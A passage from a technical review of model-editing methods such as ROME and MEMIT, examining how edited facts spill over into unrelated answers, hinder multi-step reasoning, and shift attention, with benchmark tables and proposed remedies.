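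Edits to several facts about one subject show that an edited vector can support different answers too. Changing both Microsoft's founder and its headquarters with separate edits would require the matrix to return two different values for a single key, which is impossible. MEMIT-Merge, an editor that Liu and colleagues analyze, instead searches for one value that produces the new answer to each question. They report that edited models recall the new facts perfectly when the prompt repeats the original statement. When they phrased the queries as instructions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, success fell to about 75 percent, compared with only 50 and 36 percent for ordinary MEMIT.

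A model can therefore give different answers to questions about the same subject, even when the key is identical. MEMIT-Merge's search includes prompts about Microsoft that require different answers, so a vector that produced "Steve Jobs" after every mention of the company would fail. ROME's search for a single edit has no such prompts apart from "Microsoft is a". Liu and colleagues also found that the gradients for different relations of one subject were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.04 to 0.08. A small step towards a new founder would then have little effect on the answer about the headquarters. This holds only near the point where they measured the gradients, and ROME moves the vector much further.

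The change reaches every question about Microsoft because of the key, and nothing in the search confines its effect to the founder. But the key and the search don't explain which parts of the model turn the vector into "Steve Jobs" when the question asks for a date. One possibility is attention, since the last token may draw too heavily on the edited name and too little on the rest of the question.

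## Prompts that repeat the edited fact, and multi-step questions

Editing who a model says founded Microsoft can affect its answer to a question about another company if the prompt mentions Microsoft first. The edit can also interfere with answers that depend on the new fact, such as which college Microsoft's founder attended.

### "Loud facts"

The Louvre example that led to CounterFact+ came from a hackathon run by Apart Research. In *Results from the interpretability hackathon*, the prompt that produced "Rome" was "Louvre is cool. Barack Obama is from". The participants called this problem "loud facts", meaning that the new association is so strong that any mention of the Louvre triggers it. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues kept the name in their 2023 study, which grew out of the hackathon. They also noticed that the edit considerably raised the model's highest logit, which suggests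 that the edit did more than replace "Paris" with "Rome" where appropriate.

Thibodeau (2022), in *But is it really in Rome?*, asked whether ROME "over-optimizes" its target. Before editing, GPT-2 sometimes mentioned Paris when continuing a text about the Eiffel Tower. After an edit that placed the tower in Rome, it mentioned Rome much more often than it had mentioned Paris. The results were less clear when Thibodeau used other locations, so how often a model repeats an edited fact may depend on the target.

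The formula for ROME's weight change would predict loud facts. In "Microsoft is a large company. Amazon was founded by", the edited layer adds its full change at "Microsoft", and later layers can still use the changed vector when the model names Amazon's founder.

### Adding the edited sentence to CounterFact's prompts

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues tested edited versions of GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters), GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on CounterFact's neighborhood prompts twice, once with the prompts unchanged and once with the edited sentence in front. The table gives the Neighborhood Score, the share of prompts on which the correct answer is more probable than the edit target.

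| Model | Editor | Without the sentence | With the sentence | Drop | Drop beyond the unedited model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | None | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.29 | – |
| GPT-2 Medium | FT-L | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 Medium | ROME | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| GPT-2 XL | None | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.26 | – |
| GPT-2 XL | FT-L | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
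| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| GPT-J | None | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.20 | – |
| GPT-J | FT-L | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.22 |

ROME and MEMIT look almost harmless until the prompt repeats the edited fact. The edited models then give the edit target a higher probability than the correct answer on most prompts. Part of this drop in scores is unrelated to editing, because the unedited models' scores also fall. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suggest that the cause may be recency bias, a tendency to repeat words from recent text. But ROME's drop is more than twice the unedited model's in all three cases.

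Norm-limited fine-tuning (FT-L) is the best editor on this test because its drop is only slightly larger than the unedited model's. But as Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues acknowledge, its edits often fail when the question is reworded, so the result is weak evidence of how a successful edit by fine-tuning would behave.

Neighborhood KL divergence (NKL) needs no such subtraction, because it compares the edited and unedited models on the same prompt. On GPT-J, adding the sentence multiplied the divergence by about 5 for ROME, 11 for MEMIT and 1.6 for FT-L. On GPT-2 XL, the factors were 22, 31 and 1.3. MEMIT's factors are the largest only because its divergence was so low without the sentence. Even with the sentence added, MEMIT's divergence was about half of ROME's on GPT-J and about a quarter on GPT-2 XL.

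### Separating the edit from copying

EVOKE allows a more direct comparison because Zhang and colleagues made its prefix prompts by adding the edited sentence to its relation-overlap prompts. The table gives the edit target's average probability, in percent, with and without that sentence.

| Editor | GPT-J, without | GPT-J, with | Llama 2 7B, without | Llama 2 7B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 4.60 | 1.18 | 16.42 |
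| Fine-tuning | 56.46 | 77.43 | 23.12 | 51.48 |
| FT-L | 1.40 | 7.05 | 1.54 | 16.90 |
| MEND | 13.33 | 36.31 | not reported | not reported |
| ROME | 2.51 | 26.13 | 2.09 | 22.80 |
| MEMIT | 0.95 | 18.30 | 3.87 | 40.76 |

On GPT-J, adding the sentence raised the target's probability by 24 percentage points after a ROME edit, compared with 4 points in the unedited model. The probability was highest after fine-tuning, at 77 percent, but it was already 56 percent without the sentence. After ROME and MEMIT edits, by contrast, nearly all of the spillover on these prompts depends on the sentence.

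For Llama 2 7B, however, the sentence raised the target's probability by 21 points after ROME and by 15 points without an edit. Most of ROME's apparent damage is therefore copying that the unedited model also does. After MEMIT, the increase was 37 points, so copying explains less than half of it.

In unedited GPT-J, adding the sentence also raised the average probability of the correct answer from 9 to 17 percent, presumably because it shows what kind of answer should follow. This explains why, in the 2023 study, unedited GPT-J's Neighborhood Score fell when the sentence was added, while the average probability of the correct answer minus that of the target rose from 0.07 to 0.11. The target overtook the correct answer on more prompts, but the correct answer gained more probability on average. After ROME, adding the sentence lowered the same difference from 0.05 to −0.12.

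Subtracting the unedited model's result doesn't fully separate the edited fact's effect from copying, because the edit might also make the model copy names from the prompt more readily. The sentence "Microsoft was founded by Steve Jobs" contains both the subject that triggers the edit and a name the model can copy. A prefix like "Louvre is cool" avoids this problem because it doesn't mention Rome. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both used the full edited sentence in their benchmarks, so the evidence that an edited answer surfaces when the prompt mentions only the subject comes mostly from individual examples.

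### More models and editors

Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on five models. The table gives the models' Distract Neighborhood Scores, in percent, measured with the edited sentence placed before the prompt.

| Model | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT | PMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 56.0 | 47.1 | 32.6 | 49.1 |
| GPT-J 6B | 62.0 | 30.4 | 38.0 | 39.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.3 | 52.2 | 30.6 | 32.1 |
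| Llama 2 13B | 62.6 | 55.7 | 35.8 | 43.3 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 58.3 | 8.8 | 16.2 | 7.4 |

The GPT-J scores for the unedited model, ROME and MEMIT are within three points of the 2023 scores, although the two teams used different sets of edits. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues saw preliminary signs that editing harms larger models less, but they cautioned that larger models also do better on these prompts before any edit. GPT-NeoX, the largest model in the later study, has the lowest score with every editing method.

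For ROME, the model family seems to matter more than size. The score fell by 7 to 12 points on the three Llama-type models, compared with 32 on GPT-J and 50 on GPT-NeoX. This agrees with the small effect that EVOKE found for ROME on Llama 2 7B. MEMIT lowered the score by at least 23 points on every model, so it shows no such pattern. The reason for the difference is unclear.

Wang and colleagues also tested MEND and WISE on GPT-J. WISE leaves the original weights in place and stores edits in a side memory, with a gate that controls when that memory is used. Both methods scored below 6 percent when the edited sentence came before the unrelated question. Without that sentence, MEND had scored only 12 percent, but WISE had scored 67 percent. The edited sentence probably opens WISE's gate, so the side memory also handles the unrelated question that follows. An edit that generalizes too widely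 can't explain WISE's low score, because WISE made the new answer more probable than the old one on only 39 percent of reworded prompts.

The added damage was much smaller when the new facts came from zsRE and recent Wikipedia data. With these facts, ROME lowered GPT-J's score from 35 to 32 percent. The unedited score was already low, perhaps because many of the new objects were plausible before editing. The unedited GPT-J gave the new object a higher probability than the old one on 53 percent of the editing prompts. These edits still caused the large drop on subject-overlap questions described in the previous section.

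An edited fact with an inflated probability may also disrupt tasks that don't involve recalling facts. To test this, Wang and colleagues put the edited sentence before questions from PIQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday physical reasoning. On the four smaller models, accuracy after editing was at most 1.2 points below the unedited model's. On GPT-NeoX it fell by 2 points with MEMIT, 4 with ROME and 12 with PMET. A multiple-choice test can't show whether the edited answer would surface in unrelated questions, because a model can't answer "Steve Jobs" when that isn't among the options.

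### How an edit helps and hinders multi-step answers

Answering the question about the founder's college means first identifying the founder and then recalling where that person studied. The table gives GPT-J's results, in percent, averaged over all of EVOKE's multi-step questions. The names from the running example show what each column means.

| Editor | Probability of old answer (Harvard) | Probability of new answer (Reed College) | Probability of edit target (Steve Jobs) | New answer beats old | New answer beats target |
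|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.61 | 5.20 | 0.27 | 31 | 94 |
| Fine-tuning | 8.35 | 8.91 | 42.51 | 73 | 26 |
| FT-L | 10.77 | 9.40 | 3.28 | 50 | 86 |
| MEND | 12.21 | 5.67 | 3.94 | 35 | 84 |
| ROME | 3.65 | 17.96 | 41.03 | 81 | 35 |
| MEMIT | 5.82 | 18.49 | 25.80 | 76 | 50 |

ROME more than tripled the probability of the correct new answer and cut that of the old one by 71 percent, so the model is clearly using the new fact. But the probability of the edit target also rose, from almost nothing to 41 percent, making it the main competitor to the correct answer.

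Both changes can come from the same vector. ROME changes what the model retrieves for "Microsoft" so that it leads to Steve Jobs, as the first step requires. But ROME optimized the vector to make "Steve Jobs" the next words, so the vector also promotes that name as the final answer, where it competes with the result of the second step.

Raising the target's probability isn't enough to help with reasoning. Fine-tuning raised it as much as ROME did, but the new answer's probability rose less than a third as much. MEND barely changed the probability of either the old or the new answer, which fits its poor results on reworded questions.

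A test that checks only the model's final answer would not distinguish between these failures. With ROME, the model ranked the new answer above the old one on 81 percent of questions, but above the edit target on only 35 percent. On at least 46 percent of questions, the new answer therefore ranked above the old one but no higher than the target, as when the model rates "Reed College" above "Harvard" but not above "Steve Jobs". It would be wrong to count all of these as failures to use the new fact, because the edit had already made the new answer more likely relative to the old one.

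Zhang and colleagues give an example of this in generated text. They edited GPT-J to place Bhamdoun, a town in Lebanon, in Portugal, and asked for the capital of the country Bhamdoun is in. After ROME, the model answered "Portugal", then named Lisbon as Portugal's capital in the next sentence. After MEND, it answered "Baghdad, Iraq". Both first answers are wrong, but only the ROME-edited model had connected Bhamdoun with Portugal.

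In the college question, a high probability for "Steve Jobs" is an error only when the model has to give the final answer immediately. If the model writes out its reasoning, the name is a correct intermediate step and can lead to "Reed College".

### Removing the edit target from the possible answers

If the edit target is blocking the correct answer, the model should give that answer once the target is removed. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, tested this on GPT-J with two-step questions from MQuAKE, a benchmark for edited models. For example, one edit changes the world's tallest building from the Burj Khalifa to the Eiffel Tower, so the correct answer to a question about which country the world's tallest building is in becomes France. Eight sample questions with short answers preceded the test question to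 keep the model from writing out its reasoning.

After ROME edited layer 5, the model answered 85 questions correctly. When the researchers removed the edit target from the possible outputs, the model answered 121 correctly, so the target had blocked 36 of those 121 answers, or 30 percent. In the unedited model, removing the answer to the first step raised the number of correct answers from 121 to 125, so the first-step answer had blocked only 3 percent of them.

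With the target removed, the edited model did almost as well as the unedited one. He and colleagues presumably scored the unedited model against the original answers. If so, blocking explains nearly all of the extra failures after the edit. The counts may be unreliable, because the paper also reports 28.3 percent accuracy on 240 questions for this edit, which would be 68 correct answers rather than 85.

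Even so, the model still answered many questions incorrectly after the target was gone. After the layer 5 edit, it answered more than 90 percent of the separate first-step and second-step questions correctly, but only 28 percent of the combined questions. GPT-J evidently has trouble combining two facts without writing down the first, and changing the target's probability would not fix that.

### When the new fact arrives too late

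Another cause of failure that He and colleagues describe is "hopping too late", which they take from earlier work by Biran and colleagues. A model processes its layers in order, so it has to find the intermediate answer early enough for later layers to look up the second fact. If the second fact is stored in an earlier layer, the model has already passed it.

This predicts that the best layer depends on which step the edit changes. The results agree:

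| Layer edited by ROME | Edit changes the first step: two-step accuracy | Edit changes the second step: two-step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% |

Edits to later layers also carry over less well to reworded questions, which could alone explain the decline in the first column. He and colleagues therefore divided two-step accuracy by the accuracy on reworded questions about the edited fact alone. The opposite trends remain after this adjustment. Moving the edit from layer 5 to layer 20 lowers the adjusted figure from about 31 to 10 percent for first-step edits and raises it from about 5 to 36 percent for second-step edits.

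Thibodeau had seen a similar failure in informal tests. After an edit changed Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, GPT-2 still gave French when the prompt identified the actress by a film instead of by name. The prompt didn't contain the key for her name, so the edit was unlikely to take effect. In this case the model does fail to use the new fact, and making the edit target less probable wouldn't help.

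Some failures fit both explanations. According to the hackathon summary, a model edited to place the Louvre in Rome didn't place it in Italy. The model may not have combined the new location with the fact that Rome is in Italy, or "Rome" may have displaced "Italy" as the answer. Comparing the probabilities of "Rome", "Italy" and "France" would help distinguish the two.

He and colleagues tried to solve the timing problem by writing the same fact into several layers. With six copies, average two-step accuracy rose from 16 to 32 percent. All of the gain came from questions where the edit changed the second step, on which accuracy rose from 4 to 40 percent. Accuracy fell from 28 to 23 percent on questions where the edit changed the first step. The share of correct answers blocked by the target also rose from 30 to 56 percent, and the Neighborhood Score on CounterFact fell from 76 to 17.

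He and colleagues attribute the gain to better generalization and to more possible chains of reasoning, but spillover could account for some of it. If an edit moves the Burj Khalifa to Spain, the edit target, "Spain", also becomes the correct answer to "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" A model that answers "Spain" to most questions about a building's location would get this one right without identifying the Burj Khalifa. The six-copy model has a Neighborhood Score of 17, which means it rates the target above the correct answer for most neighboring subjects, so some of its new successes may come from spillover. Asking the same question about buildings that the edit doesn't concern would show how many of them do.

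## The role of attention to the edited subject

ROME changes what a model retrieves at the edited subject, such as "Microsoft", but the model produces its answer at the end of the prompt. Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, so when other words follow the subject, the edit can influence the answer only through attention. Wang and colleagues argue that much of the spillover arises at this step.

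### How a model recalls a fact

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced ordinary recall in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using CounterFact prompts that the models completed correctly. In the first step of recall, early layers, mainly their MLPs, add many facts about the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. The researchers listed the 50 tokens that scored highest for this vector. In the later layers, nearly half of these tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", GPT-2 XL's list included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark".

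In the second step, attention heads, the units that carry out attention within a layer, copy the requested attribute to the last token. Geva and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the subject in a few neighboring layers at a time. Doing this in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The relation therefore seems to reach the last token first and then determine which attribute is copied from the subject's vector. They found that attention extracted the answer this way in about 70 percent of predictions.

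Even in unedited models, some attention heads can extract attributes that the question didn't ask for. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes these "subject heads", which attend mostly to the subject. The model adds up the contributions of many heads, including some that respond to the relation the question asks about, so an irrelevant attribute usually doesn't become the answer. But if the vector for "Microsoft" carried an unusually strong signal for "Steve Jobs", subject heads could pass it on whatever the question was.

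Some models may recall facts differently. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* that the earliest attention layers of Qwen-based models contribute more to recall than the MLPs do. Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT-J, one of the two models for which Geva and colleagues established the two steps.

### What an edited vector could change

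A head's output at the last token is a weighted average of what it reads from every token so far:

output = Σ a_t · c_t, with a_t = exp(e_t) / Σ exp(e_u)

Here c_t is the content that the head reads from the vector at token t, and e_t is a score for how well that vector matches the last token's query. The weights a_t sum to 1. ROME does not change the head's parameters, but it changes the vector at "Microsoft", from which the head computes both the content and the score. The edit could therefore put "Steve Jobs" into the content, or raise the score and so increase the weight on "Microsoft". Wang and colleagues call the change in weights "attention drift".

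Drift also reduces the weight of the other tokens. Suppose a head gives equal scores to the six tokens of "Microsoft was founded in the year", so each has a weight of 17 percent. If the edit raises the score of "Microsoft" by 3, its weight grows to 80 percent and every other token's weight falls to 4 percent. This head then passes little information to the last token about what is being asked.

### Tracing, correlating and restoring attention

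Wang and colleagues first looked for the parts of the model responsible for the damage. They ran GPT-J, edited with ROME, on neighborhood prompts preceded by the edited sentence and stored the outputs of its modules. They then inserted some of these outputs into the original model while running it on the same prompts. Inserting MLP outputs from six consecutive layers lowered the correct answer's probability by up to 4.59 percentage points, and inserting attention outputs lowered it by up to 3.74, compared with 5.26 for the full edit.

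The MLP and attention effects add up to more than the total effect, so they can't be separate shares of the damage and are probably two points on the same path. The MLP effect peaked near layer 5, where ROME had made the edit. The attention effect appeared at the last token in the middle and upper layers, where Geva and colleagues had located the second step of recall. Some attention effect was bound to appear, since the edit can reach the last token only through attention. The experiment shows where that effect occurs, but it can't separate the attention weights from the content they act on, because a head's output combines them.

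In the second experiment, Wang and colleagues examined only the attention weights. For each prompt, they measured how far the last token's weights had drifted from those of the original model, using KL divergence summed over heads and over the relevant layers. This drift correlated with the probability of o* at 0.49 on prompts that began with the edited sentence and at 0.62 on subject-overlap questions, so it accounts for about 24 and 38 percent of the variation in a linear model. For individual tokens, they took the largest change in any head at each layer. Changes in attention to the subject's last token correlated with the probability of o* at 0.55 and 0.53 on the two sets of prompts, and changes in attention to the other tokens at 0.49 and 0.42. The gap is modest, partly because the weights sum to 1, so more attention to one token means less to the others.

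In the third experiment, Wang and colleagues ran the edited model but replaced its attention weights in ten consecutive layers with those of the original model. On one task, the probability of o* fell by up to 54.0 percent and that of the correct answer rose by 28.6 percent. On the other task, the corresponding changes were 89.6 and 739.2 percent. They don't say which task is which, but the only plausible reading is that the first pair of figures belongs to prompts with the edited sentence in front and the second to subject-overlap questions. With the edited sentence in front, the edited model gave the correct answer an average probability of 10.5 percent. A rise of 28.6 percent brings this to 13.4, close to the unedited model's 13.8, whereas a rise of 739.2 percent would bring it to 88.

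The larger figure for the correct answer is still odd, because applying it to the average for subject-overlap questions would raise that answer's probability from 3.3 to 27.6 percent, three times its level in the unedited model. This experiment probably used a different sample of prompts, so the size of the recovery is uncertain.

Wang and colleagues then restored only one number per head, the attention score from the last token to the subject's last token. In the middle and upper layers, this had nearly the same effect as restoring all the attention weights. This result is their best evidence that shifts in attention to the subject have a larger effect than other shifts in attention.

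With its original attention weights, the edited model still reads the altered content at "Microsoft", but it gives o* much less probability. Most of the spillover on subject-overlap questions, and about half of it on the other prompts, therefore depends on the changed attention weights. The altered content also contributes. If the reductions hold for the whole data set, o* still has a probability of about 5 percent on subject-overlap questions, compared with 0.6 percent for unedited GPT-J on similar questions in EVOKE. Some of this remainder may come from layers that the team did not patch.

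### Penalizing drift during the edit

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR), adds a penalty to ROME's search for the value v*:

L_total(v) = L(v) + γ · Σ KL(original attention weights ‖ attention weights with v in place)

L(v) is ROME's usual loss and γ sets the strength of the penalty. For each layer, the method finds the largest weight that any head in the unedited model gives to the subject's last token. The sum includes only heads whose weight on that token rises above this ceiling when v is inserted. If the ceiling were 0.4, a head that rose from 0.2 to 0.7 would incur the penalty, while one that rose from 0.05 to 0.35 would not. In tests on GPT-J, this rule improved both edit success and specificity compared with penalizing every head.

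When GPT-J was edited with ROME, adding SADR raised the Relation Score from 11.94 to 27.75, compared with 79.73 for the unedited model. The Distract Neighborhood Score rose from 30.42 to 49.35, compared with 61.99 for the unedited model. The new answer was more probable than the old one on 96.36 percent of reworded prompts, down from 99.58 percent without SADR. The table gives the scores for all five models after ROME with SADR, and how much of the drop caused by ROME was reversed by SADR.

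| Model | Relation Score | Loss won back | Distract Neighborhood Score | Loss won back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 29.9 | 16% | 50.5 | 39% |
| GPT-J 6B | 27.8 | 23% | 49.4 | 60% |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.7 | 29% | 58.5 | 52% |
| Llama 2 13B | 56.3 | 36% | 59.5 | 55% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 34.9 | 29% | 35.0 | 53% |

SADR reduced spillover while barely changing confidence on the editing prompt. On GPT-J, the average probability of o* on that prompt went from 99.4 to 99.3 percent, and on the three larger models it also changed by less than a percentage point. Evidently, spillover can decrease even when the model still assigns the edited fact a probability near 100 percent.

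SADR lowered confidence on reworded prompts by 11 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model. On GPT-J it fell from 76.9 to 53.7 percent (another table in the paper gives 80.3 as the starting point). This could mean that SADR merely makes edits carry over less well to any other prompt. To check, Wang and colleagues used 500 edits and also varied ROME's number of steps, its learning rate and the weight of its "Microsoft is a" penalty. At the same level of edit success, SADR preserved other answers better than any of these adjustments.

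The recovery is far from complete, especially on subject-overlap questions, where GPT-J still ranks o* above the correct answer 72 percent of the time. Attention may still contribute to the remaining damage, because SADR applies its penalty only while the model processes the editing prompt, and only when attention exceeds the ceiling. Heads may therefore still drift when the question changes. Wang and colleagues also suggest that an edit may erase or obscure other knowledge about the subject. In that case, the founding date could stay improbable even if attention returned to normal.

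Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, start from this second possibility. They argue that a subject's vector mixes many attributes together, so changing one disturbs the others. Their editor, DiKE, uses a trained module to split the vector into a part related to the edited relation and a part that holds the rest. It then edits the first part while restraining changes to the second. On their own test of other facts about the edited subject, unedited GPT-J scored 87.6, ROME 50.3, MEMIT 59.7 and DiKE 71.3. DiKE builds on MEMIT's update, and it recovered about two fifths of what MEMIT lost, without any penalty on attention. The result supports the view that the vector's content matters, but it doesn't rule out drift, because a vector that DiKE has changed less may also attract less attention.

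### Whether drift is a separate cause

ROME changes only one MLP matrix, so drift must come from the changed subject vector. It is still unclear which property of the vector causes the drift, but one candidate is its size. GPT-J rescales every vector before attention, so extra length alone can't raise an attention score, but a very large change would outweigh everything else the vector contained.

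Wang and colleagues found little evidence that the size of the edited vector matters. Its length correlated with the probability of o* at only 0.01 on the prompts that began with the edited sentence and 0.31 on subject-overlap questions. But these correlations compare edits with one another. If ROME makes nearly all subject vectors too large, size could contribute to the damage every time without predicting which edits do the most damage. The vector's distance from its original position had the same two correlations, as would be expected if the change were much larger than the original vector.

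The search itself may also be a cause, since it can lower its loss by making the subject attract attention. In 100 edits to GPT-2 XL, Wang and colleagues prevented this by blocking the gradient through the attention weights, so that the search could only improve the content. For about half of the facts, the new answer still reached a probability above 0.95. Their Distract Neighborhood Score was 40, compared with 16 after ordinary ROME and 56 before editing. For the other facts, the share of successful edits fell from 98 to 71 percent, while the Distract Neighborhood Score rose from 9 to 38. Ordinary ROME also caused more drift on the facts that were hard to edit this way, with a correlation of 0.75. The search thus seems to use attention as a shortcut, even for many facts that it could write with high confidence without it.

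Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, argue that ROME and MEMIT edits only succeed because of excessive attention to the edited subject. They trained a single mask that switches off weights at the same positions in the edited matrix, whichever fact ROME has changed. On GPT-2 XL, removing 10 percent of the matrix's weights made the old answer more probable than the new one again for 82 percent of edits not used to train the mask. When they kept the mask active while making new edits, the success rate fell from 98 to 38 percent.

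The mask shows that different edits depend on many of the same weights, and that much of the old knowledge survives. The evidence about attention is less direct. Holmov and colleagues measured how much each attention layer adds to the logit of the new answer, not how strongly it attends to the subject. That contribution would also rise if the heads attended to the subject as before but read a stronger signal from it. They did find a stronger signal at the edited layer of GPT-2 XL, where the MLP's contribution rose 35-fold, from 0.13 to 4.55. Removing it with the mask also reduced the later attention contributions, which fits the view that the subject vector becomes oversized first and the attention contributions rise as a result. The mask may block new edits simply because it deletes part of what ROME writes. The experiment with blocked gradients suggests that many edits to the same model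 can succeed without a search that targets attention.

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, give another reason not to treat a large contribution from attention as a fault in itself. They compared ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and in-context editing on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, using 120 CounterFact edits. With all four methods, attention in the middle and later layers supplied most of the increase for the new answer. In-context editing changes no weights, so this pattern can't be specific to oversized vectors. The two-step account predicts the same pattern whenever a model successfully recalls a new fact.

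Attention in later layers can also bring back the old answer. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) placed text about the old object before the editing prompt. For example, after an edit changed a model's answer for the U.S. president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, they added "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" The edited models then often answered "Joe Biden", which the team traced to particular attention heads in later layers. Some of the effect may be copying, since the added text names the old object.

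Separating the effect of the attention weights from that of the vector's content would require reversing Wang and colleagues' patching experiment, by combining the edited model's attention weights with the original vector at "Microsoft". If "Steve Jobs" stayed improbable as the answer to "When was Microsoft founded?", that would mean extra attention promotes the wrong answer only because of what the edited vector contains. If the correct date still lost probability, reduced attention to the other words in the question would also be harmful.

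## Whether limiting confidence reduces spillover

An edited model may answer unrelated questions with "Steve Jobs" because the edit made that name too probable. If so, an editing method that stops at a lower probability should cause less spillover. But if the way the method changes the model causes both high confidence and spillover, limiting confidence may do little, and other changes to the method may reduce spillover while confidence stays high. Several teams have tried methods that bear on this question, but few of those methods changed only confidence.

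### What a limit could achieve

Suppose, using invented numbers, that "Steve Jobs" has a probability of 0.6 percent after every prompt before editing, a log-odds of −5.1. An ordinary edit adds 10 to the log-odds on the editing prompt and some share of that on other prompts. A limited edit stops when "Steve Jobs" reaches 60 percent on the editing prompt, which requires adding only 5.5.

| Share of the shift that reaches the prompt | "Steve Jobs" after a shift of 10 | "Steve Jobs" after a shift of 5.5 |
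|---|---|---|
| All of it (the editing prompt) | 99% | 60% |
| 90% | 98% | 46% |
| Half | 47% | 9% |
| 5% | 1% | 0.8% |

The limit cuts the probability of "Steve Jobs" from 47 to 9 percent on an unrelated question that gets half the shift, and the name still ranks first on the editing prompt. The limit helps much less on a question that gets 90 percent of the shift, as some questions about Microsoft might after a ROME edit.

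By the table's figures, limiting confidence should also make the right answer less likely when a question about the founder is reworded, because the reworded question gets only part of the shift too. If it gets half, the limit cuts the probability of the right answer from 47 to 9 percent there as well. Shrinking the shift has the same effect on a rewording and an unrelated question that receive equal shares of it, so an editor has to change the shares to treat them differently.

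### Stopping when the new answer ranks first

Gupta and colleagues tried the most direct limit, most-probable early stopping (MPES), which ends the search for the new value as soon as the edit target is the most probable token in every context used in the search. MPES lowered the average probability of edited facts to between 0.14 and 0.61 and cut editing time by 39 to 76 percent. The table shows CounterFact scores after 10,000 edits, made in batches of 100.

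| Model | Editor | Neighborhood Score, without MPES | With MPES | Paraphrase success, without MPES | With MPES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | EMMET | 52.4 | 56.3 | 67.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 57.9 | 61.7 | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 56.0 | 60.0 | 70.3 | 82.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | EMMET | 55.8 | 58.4 | 84.1 | 88.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 61.0 | 65.9 | 64.7 | 70.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | AlphaEdit | 53.8 | 62.9 | 55.9 | 74.9 |
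| Llama 3 8B | EMMET | 49.1 | 55.7 | 75.1 | 86.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 51.3 | 50.3 | 49.3 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 52.9 | 56.5 | 63.4 | 82.1 |

The Neighborhood Score rose in eight of the nine cases, by 3 to 9 points, and fell by a point for MEMIT on Llama 3 8B. This is weak evidence that inflated confidence causes spillover, because the probabilities come from single edits, while the scores come from models that had received 10,000 edits. By then the models had lost much of their knowledge. Without MPES, their Neighborhood Scores were between 49 and 61, not far from chance.

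MPES also helped the models keep their earlier edits. With AlphaEdit on Llama 2 7B, it raised the share of edits that still held at the end from 61 to 84 percent. Gupta and colleagues argue that over-optimizing each new fact erases both older edits and general abilities. If so, MPES could raise the Neighborhood Score by preventing general damage, even if the edit target had not been displacing the right answers. The Neighborhood Score also doesn't measure spillover on other questions about the edited subject.

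A penalty on weight changes, which doesn't limit confidence directly, sometimes reduced spillover more than MPES did. With MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, the penalty raised the Neighborhood Score from 51.3 to 58.5, and adding MPES raised it to 60.1. On Llama 2 7B, MPES alone scored 65.9, but the penalty alone scored 59.7, slightly below ordinary MEMIT.

Paraphrase success fell only for MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, where MPES also lowered confidence the most, to 0.14. That is far below the 0.39 that the same model gives to facts from pretraining. MEMIT may write only part of what its search finds into the weights. If so, stopping the search as soon as the target ranks first leaves no margin for that loss.

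### Norm limits, more layers and extra examples

Zhang and colleagues used EVOKE to test four general remedies for overfitting. One was the norm limit in FT-L, which they loosened step by step. Looser limits made more edits succeed, both on the original prompt and on rewordings, but also increased spillover, which was pronounced by the time edits carried over well to rewordings. A norm limit weakens the whole edit, so it acts much like the smaller shift in the illustration.

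Spreading a MEMIT edit over more layers had a similar effect. The team kept the highest edited layer fixed and lowered the cap on the search as they added layers. Spillover decreased, and success on reworded questions fell slightly. Making many edits in one batch didn't help.

The fourth remedy was extra training text, but only statements of other facts about the same subject reduced spillover. They did so on all four types of question. GPT-4o wrote ten of these statements for each edit, in the same form as the subject-overlap test questions, so some of the gain on those questions may come from practice on similar material. Such practice is less likely to explain the gains on the other three types.

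This trial put no limit on confidence in the edited fact, yet adding five such statements to MEMIT's search was enough to reduce spillover.

### Learning from a model that has been told the fact

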